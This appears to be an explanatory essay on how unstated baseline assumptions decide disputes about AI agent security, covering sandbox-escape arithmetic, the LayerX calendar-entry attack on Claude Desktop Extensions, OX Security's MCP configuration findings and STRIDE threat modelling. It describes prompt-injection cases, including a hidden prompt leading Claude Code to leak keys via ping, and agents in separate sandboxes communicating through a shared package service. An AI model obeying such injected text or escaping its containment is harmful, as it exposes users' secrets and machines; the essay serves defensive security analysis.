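# How hidden baseline assumptions decide arguments about AI agent security

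## What a baseline assumption is and how it can settle an argument

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, that uses tools to take actions over many steps, such as running code, reading web pages and sending messages. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a model "calling tools in a loop". Agent security is the part of computer security that deals with the harm an agent can do, either on its own or because an outsider manipulated it.

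Two engineers can agree on every fact about an agent, down to which files it can open, and still disagree about whether it is secure. Often this is because they have different baseline assumptions, the things each took as given before the argument started. One might assume that the machine running the agent has not been compromised, while the other assumes that an attacker already controls it. People seldom state these assumptions because they see them as part of the situation rather than as claims.

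### The vocabulary

Prompt injection is text placed in material that an agent reads, which the agent follows as an instruction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, describes a case involving Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A prompt hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys on the developer's machine and run the network command ping on an address that contained them. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker's server. Claude Code asked a human before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running ping.

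A sandbox is an environment meant to limit what a program or agent can reach. Android phones use sandboxes so that a game cannot simply open a banking app's files. A trust boundary is a point in a system where the receiving side no longer trusts data or commands without checking them. For example, an app has to request files through the kernel (the core of the operating system), which checks each request, so there is a trust boundary between the app and the kernel.

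The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. In the phone example it includes the kernel, because a bug in the kernel's checks might allow access to anything. "Trusted" only means that the claim no longer holds if the component fails, though the word can suggest that the component is reliable.

A threat model specifies what a design protects, which attackers it protects against, what those attackers can do, and which parts of the system are assumed to work. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the adversary controls some of the web pages, documents or tool outputs that the agent encounters, but needs no access to the model's internals and no earlier compromise of the trusted computing base. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, excludes physical attacks and compromise of the host machine's kernel. It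 also classes a poor decision by the agent as a reliability problem, not a security one, if the decision breaks no stated rule. The agent's owner may disagree when such a decision is expensive.

### The form of a security claim

Most claims in this literature have the form "property P holds against attackers of class A, provided the components in set T work correctly". P might be "the customer records stay private". A is then the class of attackers trying to get those records, and T is the trusted computing base.

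Some papers state their baseline assumptions openly. *Right to History* (2026), which presents a kernel for keeping verifiable records of what agents do, lists four numbered trust assumptions. It assumes that the kernel correctly implements the protocol, that the processor and storage work, and that the agent is untrusted and may output anything. The fourth assumption covers the cryptography. The assumption about the kernel could be wrong, because the paper leaves machine-checked verification of it to future work.

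Changing a baseline assumption can reverse the verdict on a system's security even when the system stays the same. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the classic example, a four-letter password, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). A person typing one guess every five seconds (an illustrative speed) would need about 26 days to try all 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities, and might well give up. A computer making a million guesses a second would need less than half a second. We therefore can't say whether a four-letter password is secure without first specifying who or what is guessing.

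Changing T has the same effect, and agent designs published within a year of each other differ in this way. *AgentKernel* relies on part of the host's kernel and treats a compromise of that part as out of scope. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) counts the cloud operator, the company that runs the host, among the adversaries. It relies on confidential computing hardware, meaning processors built to shield a running program from the machine's operator, and on a small set of software that manages the agents. Suppose a dishonest administrator takes over the host's kernel and reads the agent's memory. *AgentKernel*'s security claim still holds, because this attack is outside its threat model, but it is an attack the second design is meant to prevent. One reviewer can therefore call *AgentKernel* secure under its own threat model, another can call it insecure under the second paper's, and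 both can be right.

Some such pairs of statements still contradict each other. Adding attackers to A, or removing components from T, makes a claim stronger, and a system that satisfies the stronger claim also satisfies the weaker one. Someone who says "secure, even against the cloud operator" therefore contradicts someone who says "insecure, even with an honest operator". A verdict of "secure" and a verdict of "insecure" can both be true only when the critic assumes an attacker, or a failed component, that the defender's claim does not cover.

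Papers that state such conditions tend to do so openly. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026), on checks that run before an agent's action takes effect, offers "conditional safety guarantees", with proofs that assume the trusted components are correct. Its model does not cover a database that returns false information. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, lists the usual premises about hardware and notes that "they are still assumptions" and that the guarantees weaken if they fail. Christodorescu and colleagues note that an assessment covers only a given set of components, so a change to the trusted computing base or its boundary calls for a new assessment, which is easy to forget when products change every few weeks.

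Nobody reduces T to nothing. Saltzer and Schroeder called security a "negative kind of requirement": to prove it, one must show that one has anticipated every possible threat. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed that the threat can be in the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run. The compiler he described inserts a back door into the login program and the same trick into any new copy of itself, while the source code of both looks clean. Defenders later turned this kind of suspicion into a working rule. Microsoft dates its "assume breach" strategy to 2009, and the NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) tells defenders to operate as though an adversary were already inside. Even this leaves something in T, because the primer calls for a check on every access request, and whatever does the checking has to work.

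### Three baselines in one formula

For an agent in a sandbox, a little arithmetic shows how much a baseline can decide. Call it an escape when an agent gets past the barrier around it. Then:

expected escapes = runs × chance of an attempt × chance that the barrier fails given an attempt

As an illustration with made-up numbers, if an agent does 10,000 runs, tries to escape in 1 run in 1,000, and the barrier fails in 1 attempt in 100, the expected number of escapes is 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.1. Each of the three baselines replaces one of these chances with a round number.

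| Baseline | What it fixes | Expected escapes in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None: both chances are estimates | Nothing | 0.1 |
| Trusted (the model) | Chance of an attempt = 0 | 0 |
| Contained | Chance that the barrier fails = 0 | 0 |
| Compromised (the model) | Chance of an attempt = 1 | 100 |

The trusted baseline is the assumption that a component behaves as intended. Here the component is the model, but people also assume this about a user's laptop or a configuration file. If the model never tries to get past the barrier, the barrier's quality hardly matters. The contained baseline is the assumption that the barrier holds whatever the agent does, in which case the model's character doesn't matter. The compromised baseline is the assumption that an adversary already controls the component, so safety has to come from something else. If the model made an attempt in every run, the barrier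 could fail no more than once in 100,000 attempts for the total to fall back to 0.1.

Few people would defend exactly zero or exactly one as their real estimate, but an argument ends up with one of these values when nobody has made an estimate.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) uses the compromised baseline. It argues that an agent's security mechanisms must remain effective even when the model has been compromised, just as an operating system should stay secure whatever its users do. This is a rule for designers, though it is easy to misread as a prediction that models will be compromised. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also treats the model as an untrusted component, without assuming or ruling out that it is misaligned or has a back door. The objection that today's models rarely misbehave doesn't contradict this rule, because designers can follow it without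 knowing how likely a model is to misbehave.

One argument can also use different baselines for different components. *AgenticOS* (2026) assumes that the hardware's isolation is reliable, that a small kernel can be formally verified or intensively audited, that the cryptography holds, and that policies and human approvals come from a trusted source. It does not assume that the agent is trustworthy or that a language model can reliably spot malicious instructions. In the formula, this sets the chance of an attempt to one and the chance that the barrier fails to zero, which gives no escapes. The conclusion follows from those values, but it depends on whether the zero is justified. Criticizing the agent's reliability does not weaken the argument, because the design does not rely on it.

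### What the product hides

Multiplying the number of runs by two fixed probabilities assumes that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. That assumption fails once agents can reuse a successful method. Suppose, with the same illustrative numbers, that the runs happen one after another and the first agent to escape leaves its method where later agents can find it. If every later attempt then succeeds, the expected number of escapes rises from 0.1 to about 0.58. If every later run uses the method, including runs that would otherwise not have attempted an escape, the expected number rises to about 480.

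In all three versions, the chance of seeing no escape in 10,000 runs is the same, about 90 percent, so an operator who sees none learns nothing about which version applies to him.

For this to happen, the runs need a shared place to leave things for each other. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that every shared mechanism is a potential path for information between its users, and in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, agents in separately sandboxed runs communicated through a shared package service. Anyone who multiplies by the number of runs assumes that no such path exists, usually without checking.

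The two chances also tend to rise together as agents become more capable. A more capable agent finds weaknesses in a barrier that a weaker one would miss. It also sees more ways to finish a task, some of which lead through the barrier, so it may try more often. If both chances rise tenfold, the expected number of escapes rises a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 10. Better models might also follow rules better and so try less often, but that would have to be measured. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* responds to the objection that a capable enough agent will defeat whatever confines it. It argues that the failures in the Hugging Face case trace back to incomplete protections and do not show that containment is inherently ineffective. Even if that is right, a failure rate measured with last year's model may not apply to this year's.

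Finally, the chance that the barrier fails is an average, and attackers do not pick their attempts at random. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a guard is itself a language model and correctly refuses unauthorised access 99 percent of the time, attackers can exploit the other 1 percent. Even if the guard's errors were random, someone with 100 independent tries would have a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. An attacker who can search for inputs that fool the guard will have a higher chance.

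### Premises that nobody states

An argument can rest on one of these baselines without mentioning it. Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme. *Enthymemes* (2006) quotes an encyclopedia definition that says such an argument is invalid as stated but becomes valid once one adds premises that seemed too obvious to mention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* gives an example from a New Hampshire newspaper, in which a Humane Society co-ordinator supported prison for an organiser of dog fights because the usual minor penalties would not deter enough. This argument also assumes that penalties for crimes should deter and that prison would deter better. Someone who thinks punishment is about what people deserve could accept the co-ordinator's stated reason without accepting the conclusion.

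"The agent runs in a sandbox, so it cannot reach the payroll database" has the same kind of gap. The missing premise is that the sandbox holds, which is the contained baseline. "The agent reads e-mail from strangers, so the payroll database will leak" needs the premises that the agent will do what some stranger writes and that nothing downstream will stop it. In a meeting, the two speakers will probably argue about the payroll database, on which they agree, rather than these premises. Safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, have a marked place for assumptions, which meetings usually lack.

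Filling in other people's premises is risky, though. Trudy Govier, in *The Problem of Missing Premises*, points out that adding the sentence "if these premises are true, then so is the conclusion" makes any argument valid. So the fact that a premise would close the gap is poor evidence that the author held it. She is also wary of too much charity, because a critic who rebuilds an opponent's case in its strongest form, now called steelmanning, may end up with a good argument that the opponent never made.

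Govier also distinguishes unstated premises from assumptions in general, because an argument can depend on things that don't fill a gap in its inference. A baseline assumption can be of either kind. "The sandbox holds" fills a gap, while "The logs we took these numbers from are accurate" supports a premise that was stated. In either case, attributing the assumption fairly requires some evidence of what the author held, such as a list of exclusions, a default setting, or a remark about who is responsible for protecting the machine. Without such evidence, the critic should label the baseline as a guess.

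### Banning the word

If two people differ only over A or T, they may not disagree about the system at all. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some term means. He starts with William James's puzzle about a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel were, but whether he went round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He did if it means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of it, then to one side of it, then behind it.

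In his test, the parties stop using the contested term and look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary on which they still disagree. That disagreement must be more than verbal and must be part of the original dispute. If there is such a sentence, the original dispute was not wholly verbal; otherwise, it was. He allows one exception, for words so basic that nobody can state the issue without them, as "good" would be in a language with no other moral word. "Secure" is not nearly that basic.

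Suppose the two reviewers of the agent on a rented cloud server can't use the word "secure". The first might say "a strander who e-mails the agent cannot get the records out, provided the host is honest". The second might say "an administrator of the host can get the records out". If each accepts the other's sentence and neither has anything to add, they disagreed only about the word "secure". Chalmers's shortcut for such cases is to split the term in two, here "secure₁" and "secure₂", and ask what, if anything, the parties still disagree about.

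Often some disagreement remains without the word. The reviewers may differ over a question of fact, such as how likely an administrator is to be dishonest, or over a non-factual question, such as whether the supplier or the customer should carry that risk. The dispute was then only partly verbal, and the reviewers can now work on the part that remains. In other disputes, nobody can set the word aside. Chalmers gives laws and contracts as examples, and the same is true when a company pays rewards for reports of "vulnerabilities", because what the word covers determines who gets the money.

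### The substitution check

Banning the word shows whether any disagreement is left, but it is less useful for showing which assumption produced the two verdicts. A substitution check shows this. You keep the facts of the dispute fixed, change one assumption, and see whether the verdict changes.

In the cloud server example, the fixed facts are that the records sit in the server's memory, the agent reads e-mail from outside, and the host's kernel can read all of that memory. The first reviewer includes the host in T. If she removed it and changed nothing else, her verdict would change from "secure" to "not secure". If the second reviewer added the host to his T, his verdict would change too, so their disagreement is about whether T should include the host. By contrast, if the server blocks all traffic to unknown addresses and the agent has no other way to send data out, dropping the assumption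 that the model resists prompt injection changes neither verdict. Debating the model's robustness would then bring the reviewers no closer to agreement.

Suppose both sides will approve a system if the formula gives at most one expected escape in 10,000 runs. With the earlier barrier, which fails once in 100 attempts, the formula gives 0.1 escapes if the model makes an attempt in 1 run in 1,000, and 100 if it makes one in every run. They would approve the system under the first assumption and refuse it under the second. With a barrier that fails once in a million attempts, the same assumptions give 0.00001 and 0.01 escapes, so two people who disagree about how often the model tries to escape can both approve the system. The limit of one escape is also an input, and people can agree on all the facts without agreeing on what it should be.

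A check that changes one assumption at a time can miss assumptions that matter only in combination. If a person trusts both the model and the barrier, both chances of failure are zero, and replacing either one alone still gives zero. Neither assumption seems to matter, because the verdict changes only when both are replaced together. Even when the verdict does change, the check doesn't show which assumption is correct or why somebody holds it. It gives the same result whether a supplier puts the host out of scope because no software can defend itself against the owner of the machine it runs on, or because the fix would be expensive.

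## Two reports Anthropic declined to fix: when is a behaviour a vulnerability?

In February and April 2026, two security companies published reports of what each called a critical vulnerability in software that Anthropic had designed. Anthropic agreed with most of their account of how the software behaves, but declined to change that behaviour, which it regarded as part of the design.

Both sides care about the word "vulnerability" because it has practical consequences. A vulnerability normally gets a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that security teams use to decide what to patch. A vendor that accepts the word also more or less accepts responsibility for the fix. Many vendors, including the makers of the open-source agent OpenClaw, therefore publish lists of behaviours they will not treat as vulnerabilities.

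### How MCP starts a tool

Both reports concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that lets an AI application use outside tools and data. Anthropic created it in late 2024, and OpenAI, Google and most makers of AI programming tools have since adopted it, according to Tom's Hardware. In MCP, the application is called the client, and it reaches each tool through a small program called the server, which may run on a remote machine or on the user's own laptop.

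A client usually connects to a server on the same machine through STDIO (standard input and output), the text channels that an operating system gives every program. CSO Online's *RCE by design* (2026) explains that the client starts the server and then exchanges messages with it over these channels. To start the server, the client reads a command from its configuration and runs it with the client's own permissions. Similarly, a desktop shortcut names a program, and double-clicking the shortcut runs whatever program it names.

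Anthropic also published software development kits (SDKs), ready-made MCP code that other companies build into their products. These kits run the configured command without checking that it starts an MCP server. If it doesn't, the client gets an error message, but only after the command has run.

### A calendar entry that ran code

LayerX, which sells browser security, tested Claude Desktop Extensions, which are MCP servers that users of Claude's desktop app can install with one click. Unlike browser extensions, they run without a sandbox and have the same access to the machine as the user. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a Google Calendar entry whose text contained instructions to run some code. The researchers asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". Claude passed the instructions to another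 extension that can run commands, which ran the code.

LayerX called this "zero-click remote code execution", meaning that an outsider can run code on someone's computer without the victim clicking on anything harmful. It said the flaw affected more than 10,000 active users and rated it 10 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. LayerX assigned that score itself, and the flaw has no CVE number, as the security site BeyondMachines noted. Even an independent score would not settle the dispute, because CVSS rates how easy and how damaging an attack is once the software is set up in a certain way, and the dispute is about who is responsible for that set-up.

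Anthropic replied that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. Anthropic described the MCP integration as a local development tool that works within the user's own environment. A spokesperson added that the victim must have "intentionally installed these tools and granted permission to run them without prompts". CSO Online's *Anthropic's DXT poses "critical RCE vulnerability" by running with full system privileges* (2026) reports that nobody, including Anthropic, disputed the facts.

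Anthropic's argument has roughly these steps:

1. The user chose to install a tool that can run commands, and let it run without asking.
2. A user who does this takes responsibility for whatever the tool then runs.
3. So the calendar attack crosses no boundary that Anthropic undertook to defend.

LayerX's argument starts from the sender of the calendar entry:

1. Anyone who can get an entry into the user's calendar can write text that Claude will read.
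2. Claude may turn that text into a command for the tool.
3. Before sending the entry, its author had no way to run commands on this machine.
4. A product that gives outsiders such a power has a vulnerability.

Anthropic's position also depends on the premise that a user's permission for a tool covers requests that began with a stranger. Anthropic never defends this premise in its statements, but there is fair evidence that it accepts it. Its spokesperson Jennifer Martinez told CSO Online that "the security boundary is defined by the user's configuration choices".

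### The airtight hatchway

Anthropic's answer draws on an old and sensible rule, that someone who already controls a machine gains nothing from another exploit on it. Raymond Chen, who has worked on Windows at Microsoft for more than thirty years, has explained the rule many times on his blog, for example in *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2024). Someone had reported that a Windows component keeps the address of a function in memory, and that an attacker who overwrites the address can make a program run code of his choice. But the demonstration began by opening that program with full access, and anyone with full access can run code there directly. Chen concluded that the real vulnerability is whatever gave the attacker that access.

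The title comes from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which Ford tells Arthur he did think of a way out, but it involved being on the other side of a hatchway that has just sealed behind them. According to the summary in wiert.me's *No, You Are Not Getting a CVE for That* (2025), a report is valid only if it shows how to get from outside the hatchway to the inside.

Simon Farnsworth, commenting on Chen's 2024 post, described the pattern of an invalid report. The attacker already has permission to do something, and some component cannot do it unless someone with the same permission modifies that component. The attacker modifies the component, then reports it as vulnerable.

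Google's browser team applies the same rule. According to Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ*, Chrome's threat model excludes attacks by someone who can log in as the user or run software with the user's permissions. Such a person can replace the browser's files, so defences inside the browser would do little to stop them. The FAQ treats infected machines the same way, because malicious code running under the user's account can do anything the user can.

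### Who wrote the instruction

Someone who sends a calendar invitation is outside the hatchway. He can place some text in front of Claude, and if the attack works, he can run commands on a laptop he has never touched. In Farnsworth's terms, he lacked the permission to begin with, so his case does not fit the pattern. It fits only if the attacker is someone else, such as the user, or Claude acting on the user's behalf. Anthropic's reply makes most sense on that reading, because the tool receives its request from Claude, Claude works for the user, and the user has allowed the tool to run.

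The Chrome FAQ distinguishes two cases that Anthropic's reply treats as one. Chrome treats what the user types into its AI features as trusted, even if someone tricked the user into pasting it. But if a web page makes those features take unintended actions or leak information, the Chrome team wants a report and may treat it as a security issue. So an organisation that firmly excludes attackers who already have access can still count an attack similar to the calendar one as a possible vulnerability.

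The substitution check gives the same answer. If the user had written the calendar entry, and the extensions, permissions and Claude's behaviour were unchanged, Claude would have run a command that the user's own note called for, after the user asked it to act on that note. LayerX could still complain that "take care of it" was a weak reason to run code, but that would be a complaint about Claude's judgment, since nobody would have gained access to anything.

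Changing who controls the configuration makes no such difference. If the user's employer had installed the extensions and locked the settings, Anthropic would have to say that the employer, not the user, had accepted the risk, but the stranger's text would still reach the tool by the same route.

Anthropic's answer also does not take a trusted model as its baseline. Martinez said that all language models are susceptible to prompt injection, and researchers measure how often it succeeds. After conceding this, Anthropic could not easily argue that Claude would refuse the instructions in the calendar, so it had to say that the user was responsible for managing the consequences.

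The disagreement is also about who the users are. "Local development tool" suggests a programmer who knows what a local server can do, whereas LayerX described people with too many meetings who want help with their calendars. One-click installation suits both groups, but the second is much less likely to understand that an extension they have given permission to might follow instructions in another extension's data.

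LayerX wrote that calendar data should never pass to a tool of this kind without "explicit, informed user consent at minimum once". Anthropic can answer that the user did consent once, when they let the tool run without prompts. The remaining dispute is whether that consent was informed and whether it covered passing calendar data to the tool.

The default setting matters too. LayerX reported that no confirmation appeared, and Anthropic said that the user must have waived confirmation beforehand. Both statements can be true, but a user who turned off a warning is in a different position from one who never saw a warning. In a January 2010 post in the hatchway series, Chen responded to someone whose exploit of a Windows component relied on a badly configured web server. He blamed the person who set up the server, but added that the reporter "might have a case if the insecure configuration is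 the default".

Experts interviewed by CSO Online split along similar lines. Roy Ben Alta, who runs an AI company and used to work at Meta, said that agents are meant to chain actions, so the remedy is to control how companies deploy them. Rock Lambros, who heads a security firm, replied that Anthropic had already built a sandbox for Claude Code and then shipped these extensions without one. His point shows that Anthropic had a safer design available, though it does not prove that the behaviour is a vulnerability.

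### The command in the configuration

The second report, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, came out in mid-April 2026. It examined the start-up step in the SDKs, which run whatever command they find in the MCP configuration. OX Security found products that let outsiders edit this configuration and therefore run commands on the product's server. The company ran commands on six live commercial services and sent more than thirty reports to the makers of affected software.

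Attackers could reach the configuration in different ways, depending on the product. Some products had a settings page open to anyone on the internet, or to anyone who registered. Others hid the STDIO option from their settings page but still accepted it in a direct request. In Windsurf, an AI programming tool, a malicious web page could get the model to rewrite the configuration.

The 150 million downloads include copies of the SDK that the reported behaviour doesn't expose to outsiders, such as one on the laptop of a programmer who writes her own configuration and shares it with nobody. OX Security counted about 7,000 publicly reachable servers and estimated that up to 200,000 instances were vulnerable. In *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, Smimite, a security practitioner who used the report to audit his company's MCP server, found the report worth reading but thought its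 headline suggested more than the technical finding supported.

Published counts of the CVE numbers range from ten to fourteen. OX Security's April report announced ten, though its table lists one number twice, for two different products. OX Security's own findings account for twelve, according to the August 2026 version of its *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*, which also lists five for similar flaws that other researchers reported, for a total of seventeen. The count of fourteen probably comes from adding some of those five to the original ten.

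Which software the CVEs name matters more. The blog post *Anthropic Built an RCE Into MCP and Called It "Expected Behavior"* (Reed, 2026) describes the first ten as CVEs against MCP, but all twelve name products that use MCP, such as LiteLLM, DocsGPT and Windsurf, and none names the SDKs. We would expect this if Anthropic is right about where the fault lies. It is weak evidence for Anthropic's position, though, because CVE numbers for MCP's own repositories come through an advisory process in which the maintainers assess each report, and the maintainers had already decided that this behaviour was intentional.

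### Who controls the configuration

OX Security first wrote to Anthropic in January 2026. Anthropic answered that running the command is an explicit part of how STDIO servers work and "does represent a secure default", according to flyingpenguin's blog post *Ox Security Report*, which takes the quotation from OX Security's paper. OX Security's April report gives Anthropic's later answer in one word, "expected".

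The Model Context Protocol project's security policy gives the fullest statement of this position. A malicious server can already run any code because someone has started it, and a malicious client already controls the server it started. The SDK therefore isn't designed to protect either from the other, and the policy states that STDIO "is not a sandbox". The published summary explicitly excludes only reports that one side can crash or stall the other, but the reasoning applies much more widely. Reports remain in scope if someone can reach the same SDK code over a remote connection, or if the flaw lets a program escape a sandbox.

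The hatchway rule applies here too, and it fits better than it did in the calendar case. A person who can edit the configuration on her own laptop can also open a terminal and type the same command. Chen's December 2010 post in the series discusses a very similar report, about a Windows function that becomes dangerous if an application passes it data from an untrusted source. He classed the report as "dubious". Chromium has comparable rules. Its *Security FAQ* counts the addition of a malicious browser extension as a security bug only if the attacker managed it without direct access to the user's profile. The main Chrome FAQ also puts a debugging port left open to the whole internet in the same class as an infected machine.

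OX Security is concerned with configuration that comes from strangers, not with the laptop's owner attacking herself. It argues that products built on the SDK inherit its behaviour, that the SDK's makers know these products accept such configuration, and that one change in the SDK would protect them all. It proposed that the SDK start only servers declared in a manifest, or at least block risky commands by default.

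Suppose that only the owner of each machine can edit its MCP configuration, and nothing else changes. Then the attacks on OX Security's list disappear, because no outsider can supply a command. If outsiders can edit the configuration, everyone agrees that something is badly wrong, and Anthropic would say that it is wrong with the product that let them in. The check can be run on both disputes:

| Assumption changed | Calendar attack | Start-up command |
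|---|---|---|
| The user wrote all the text that the model read | No attack | Attack still works wherever outsiders can edit the settings |
| Only the owner can edit the configuration | Attack still works, since it never needed to edit anything | No attack |

Windsurf is the awkward case because it involves both assumptions. A stranger's text reaches the model, and the model then edits the configuration. Comparing Windsurf with similar tools is also close to a natural experiment. OX Security found the same weakness in Cursor, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, but those tools ask the user at least once before the configuration changes. Windsurf did not ask, and it was the only one of these tools to receive a CVE number for OX Security's finding. Cursor replied that the behaviour is by design, since the user must click to accept the edit.

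Whether the behaviour counted as a vulnerability therefore depended on one click. It is fair to doubt that the click should matter so much, since the advisory points out that users may approve the edit without knowing what is in it. The LayerX case raises the same doubt about whether permission still counts when the person giving it cannot tell what it covers.

Some vendors relied on the contained baseline instead. They told OX Security that the commands run inside a sandbox, which keeps an attacker away from other customers' data. OX Security accepted this, but replied that the attacker could still use the free computing power to mine cryptocurrency. The two sides want the system to protect different things. The vendors' claim is about data privacy, and even if the sandbox protects that perfectly, the vendor can still have to pay for a large amount of electricity used by the attacker.

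### Is this just about who pays?

A less flattering explanation is that both disputes are about money. Whoever is responsible for a vulnerability has to fix it, so each company prefers a definition that makes someone else responsible. Much of what the parties said fits this. Roy Paz, LayerX's principal AI security researcher, told CSO Online that a fix would take Anthropic weeks and force a full redesign, and he told Infosecurity Magazine that the industry needs a model of "shared responsibility". In ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, the OX Security researchers say that "developers are not security engineers" and accuse the industry of shifting the blame. The accusers also have products to sell. OX Security's report announces that its products now detect the flaw, and LayerX, which complains that Claude works outside the browser's sandbox, sells browser security.

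The work of fixing a behaviour doesn't fully explain why vendors resist calling it a vulnerability. Chen's 2013 post describes a file that could force a Windows machine to restart if someone created it in a certain folder, which only administrators could write to. Chen thanked the reporter and promised that Microsoft would fix the problem, but still said it was not a security vulnerability. The difference between Windsurf and its competitors also suggests that something besides work matters, because asking for one click takes each company about the same effort.

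The money explanation does better when one looks at who is left with the responsibility. In the OX Security dispute, Anthropic supplied a component and held that the developers of client applications must keep hostile input away from it. LangChain, another supplier, likewise said that the application's author must check input from untrusted sources. In the LayerX dispute, Anthropic developed the client application. By the rule it had applied to others, checking what a calendar entry could set in motion looks like its own job, yet it left that job to the user. The two situations differ somewhat, since the calendar text went to a tool that was already running and not to the start-up step. Still, if a company's principle passes the work to the next party whichever role the company has, its interests probably had some part in choosing that principle.

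Anthropic's changes afterwards took little effort. After OX Security's first report, it updated its security policy to say that people should use STDIO adapters "with caution". flyingpenguin, who promotes a competing tool, dismissed this as a change to a document and not to the code. By August 2026 the project's written guidance was fairly strict. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* still says that STDIO is "not inherently vulnerable", but it requires any client with one-click set-up to show the user the exact command and get approval before connecting a new local server. It also recommends running such servers in a sandbox with minimal permissions. Claude Desktop has one-click set-up, so these rules apply to Anthropic's own product too, and the extensions that LayerX tested in February had no sandbox.

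Anthropic may also not have been able to change the protocol alone, although the headlines suggest it could. It had given MCP to a foundation within the Linux Foundation in December 2025, a month before OX Security contacted it, but everyone involved continued to treat the decision as Anthropic's.

The two sides' interests explain why they fight over the label, and perhaps why a vendor draws its boundary where it does. They are less useful for predicting which behaviours fall on which side of the boundary once it is drawn.

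Whether or not the behaviour counts as a vulnerability, we can ask who could prevent the attacks most reliably. The number of affected projects is a reason to make the fix in the SDK. OX Security counted more than 200 open-source projects. If each had a 90 percent chance of filtering its configuration correctly (a made-up and probably generous figure), about 20 would remain open to attack. *RCE by design* reports that few developers had tried to filter commands.

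But the SDK's makers would face the same difficulty as the developers who did try to filter commands. Flowise and Upsonic, two tools for building agents, allowed only a short list of commands, and OX Security got past both lists by using a program they allowed. flyingpenguin concludes that leaving the problem to developers doesn't work. The bypasses count equally against the command filter that OX Security wanted in the SDK, where a single mistake would affect every product at once. Starting only the servers that a manifest declares looks more robust, because the SDK would no longer need to distinguish harmless commands from harmful ones. Each product would still have to make sure that strangers can't write the manifest.

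## OpenClaw and the practice of writing threat models down

Disputes like the two over Anthropic's tools are easier to settle if the vendor wrote down its threat model before anyone reported a flaw. Internet engineers have been writing threat models down for more than twenty years. The maintainers of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, have written theirs in unusual detail, so their documents are a good test of how much the practice helps.

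### Trusted computers, hostile wires

In 2003 Eric Rescorla and Brian Korver published *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, usually called RFC 3552. RFCs are the documents that define the internet's protocols, and each must have a section on security. Rescorla and Korver told RFC writers to list in that section the attacks the protocol resists, those it doesn't resist, and those that are out of scope, with the reason for leaving them out.

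They also supplied a default threat model. Authors may use a trusted baseline for the computers at the two ends of a connection, assuming that no attacker controls them. They should use a compromised baseline for the network in between, assuming that an attacker controls nearly all of it and can read, delete or forge any message. The computers are assumed to be safe because it is extremely hard to protect a conversation when the attacker already controls one of them, though a good protocol can still limit the damage.

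By 2020 some engineers thought the default was out of date. Jari Arkko and Stephen Farrell argued in a draft called *Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model* that encryption had made attacks on traffic in transit much harder, so more of the remaining harm came from the endpoints. These included compromised devices and services that work as designed but misuse what their users tell them. They wanted protocol designers to consider that one party to the conversation might be the adversary.

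Agents are another problem for the old default. Suppose a stranger sends an agent an e-mail with hidden instructions over a perfectly encrypted connection. The message arrives exactly as the stranger wrote it, at a computer no attacker controls, so under RFC 3552's default nothing has gone wrong yet. The attack succeeds when the agent reads the message and follows the hidden instructions.

### Six threats to one small agent

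Adam Shostack, who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft, reduces the practice to four questions. What are we working on? What can go wrong? What are we going to do about it? Did we do a good job? Many baseline assumptions are made in answering the first question, because whoever draws the system diagram decides what to leave out.

For the second question, many teams use STRIDE, a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg wrote at Microsoft in 1999. Its letters stand for six kinds of threat. A small shop, for example, could apply it to an agent that reads customers' e-mails, looks up orders in a database, writes replies and can refund up to £50 per order.

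| STRIDE category | What could go wrong at the shop | Assumption that would remove the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (posing as someone else) | A stranger writes in a customer's name and asks where the parcel is | The mail system verifies every sender |
| Tampering (altering data) | Someone edits the refund policy that the agent consults | Only honest staff can edit that file |
| Repudiation (denying an action) | Nobody can establish who asked for a refund | The logs are complete and nobody can change them |
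| Information disclosure | The agent puts another customer's address in a reply | The database returns only the sender's own orders |
| Denial of service | One person's endless e-mails use up the day's budget for the model | A spending cap per sender works |
| Elevation of privilege (gaining powers one should not have) | An e-mail instructs the agent to refund an order that doesn't qualify, and it obeys | The model ignores instructions in e-mails |

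STRIDE provides the left-hand column and helps a team fill in the middle one. The right-hand column is an addition to STRIDE and lists six assumptions. Each assumption that someone takes for granted removes one threat from their list, so two people looking at the same shop can finish with anywhere from zero to six threats.

Prompt injection, in the bottom row, could also be classed as spoofing, because the e-mail poses as an instruction from the shop, or as tampering, because it alters the text the model works from. The choice matters because it suggests a remedy. A team that files the attack under spoofing will probably start checking who sent each e-mail, which won't stop a genuine customer who wants a refund he isn't owed. The £50 limit helps however the attack is classified, because it applies whether or not the model follows the e-mail's instruction.

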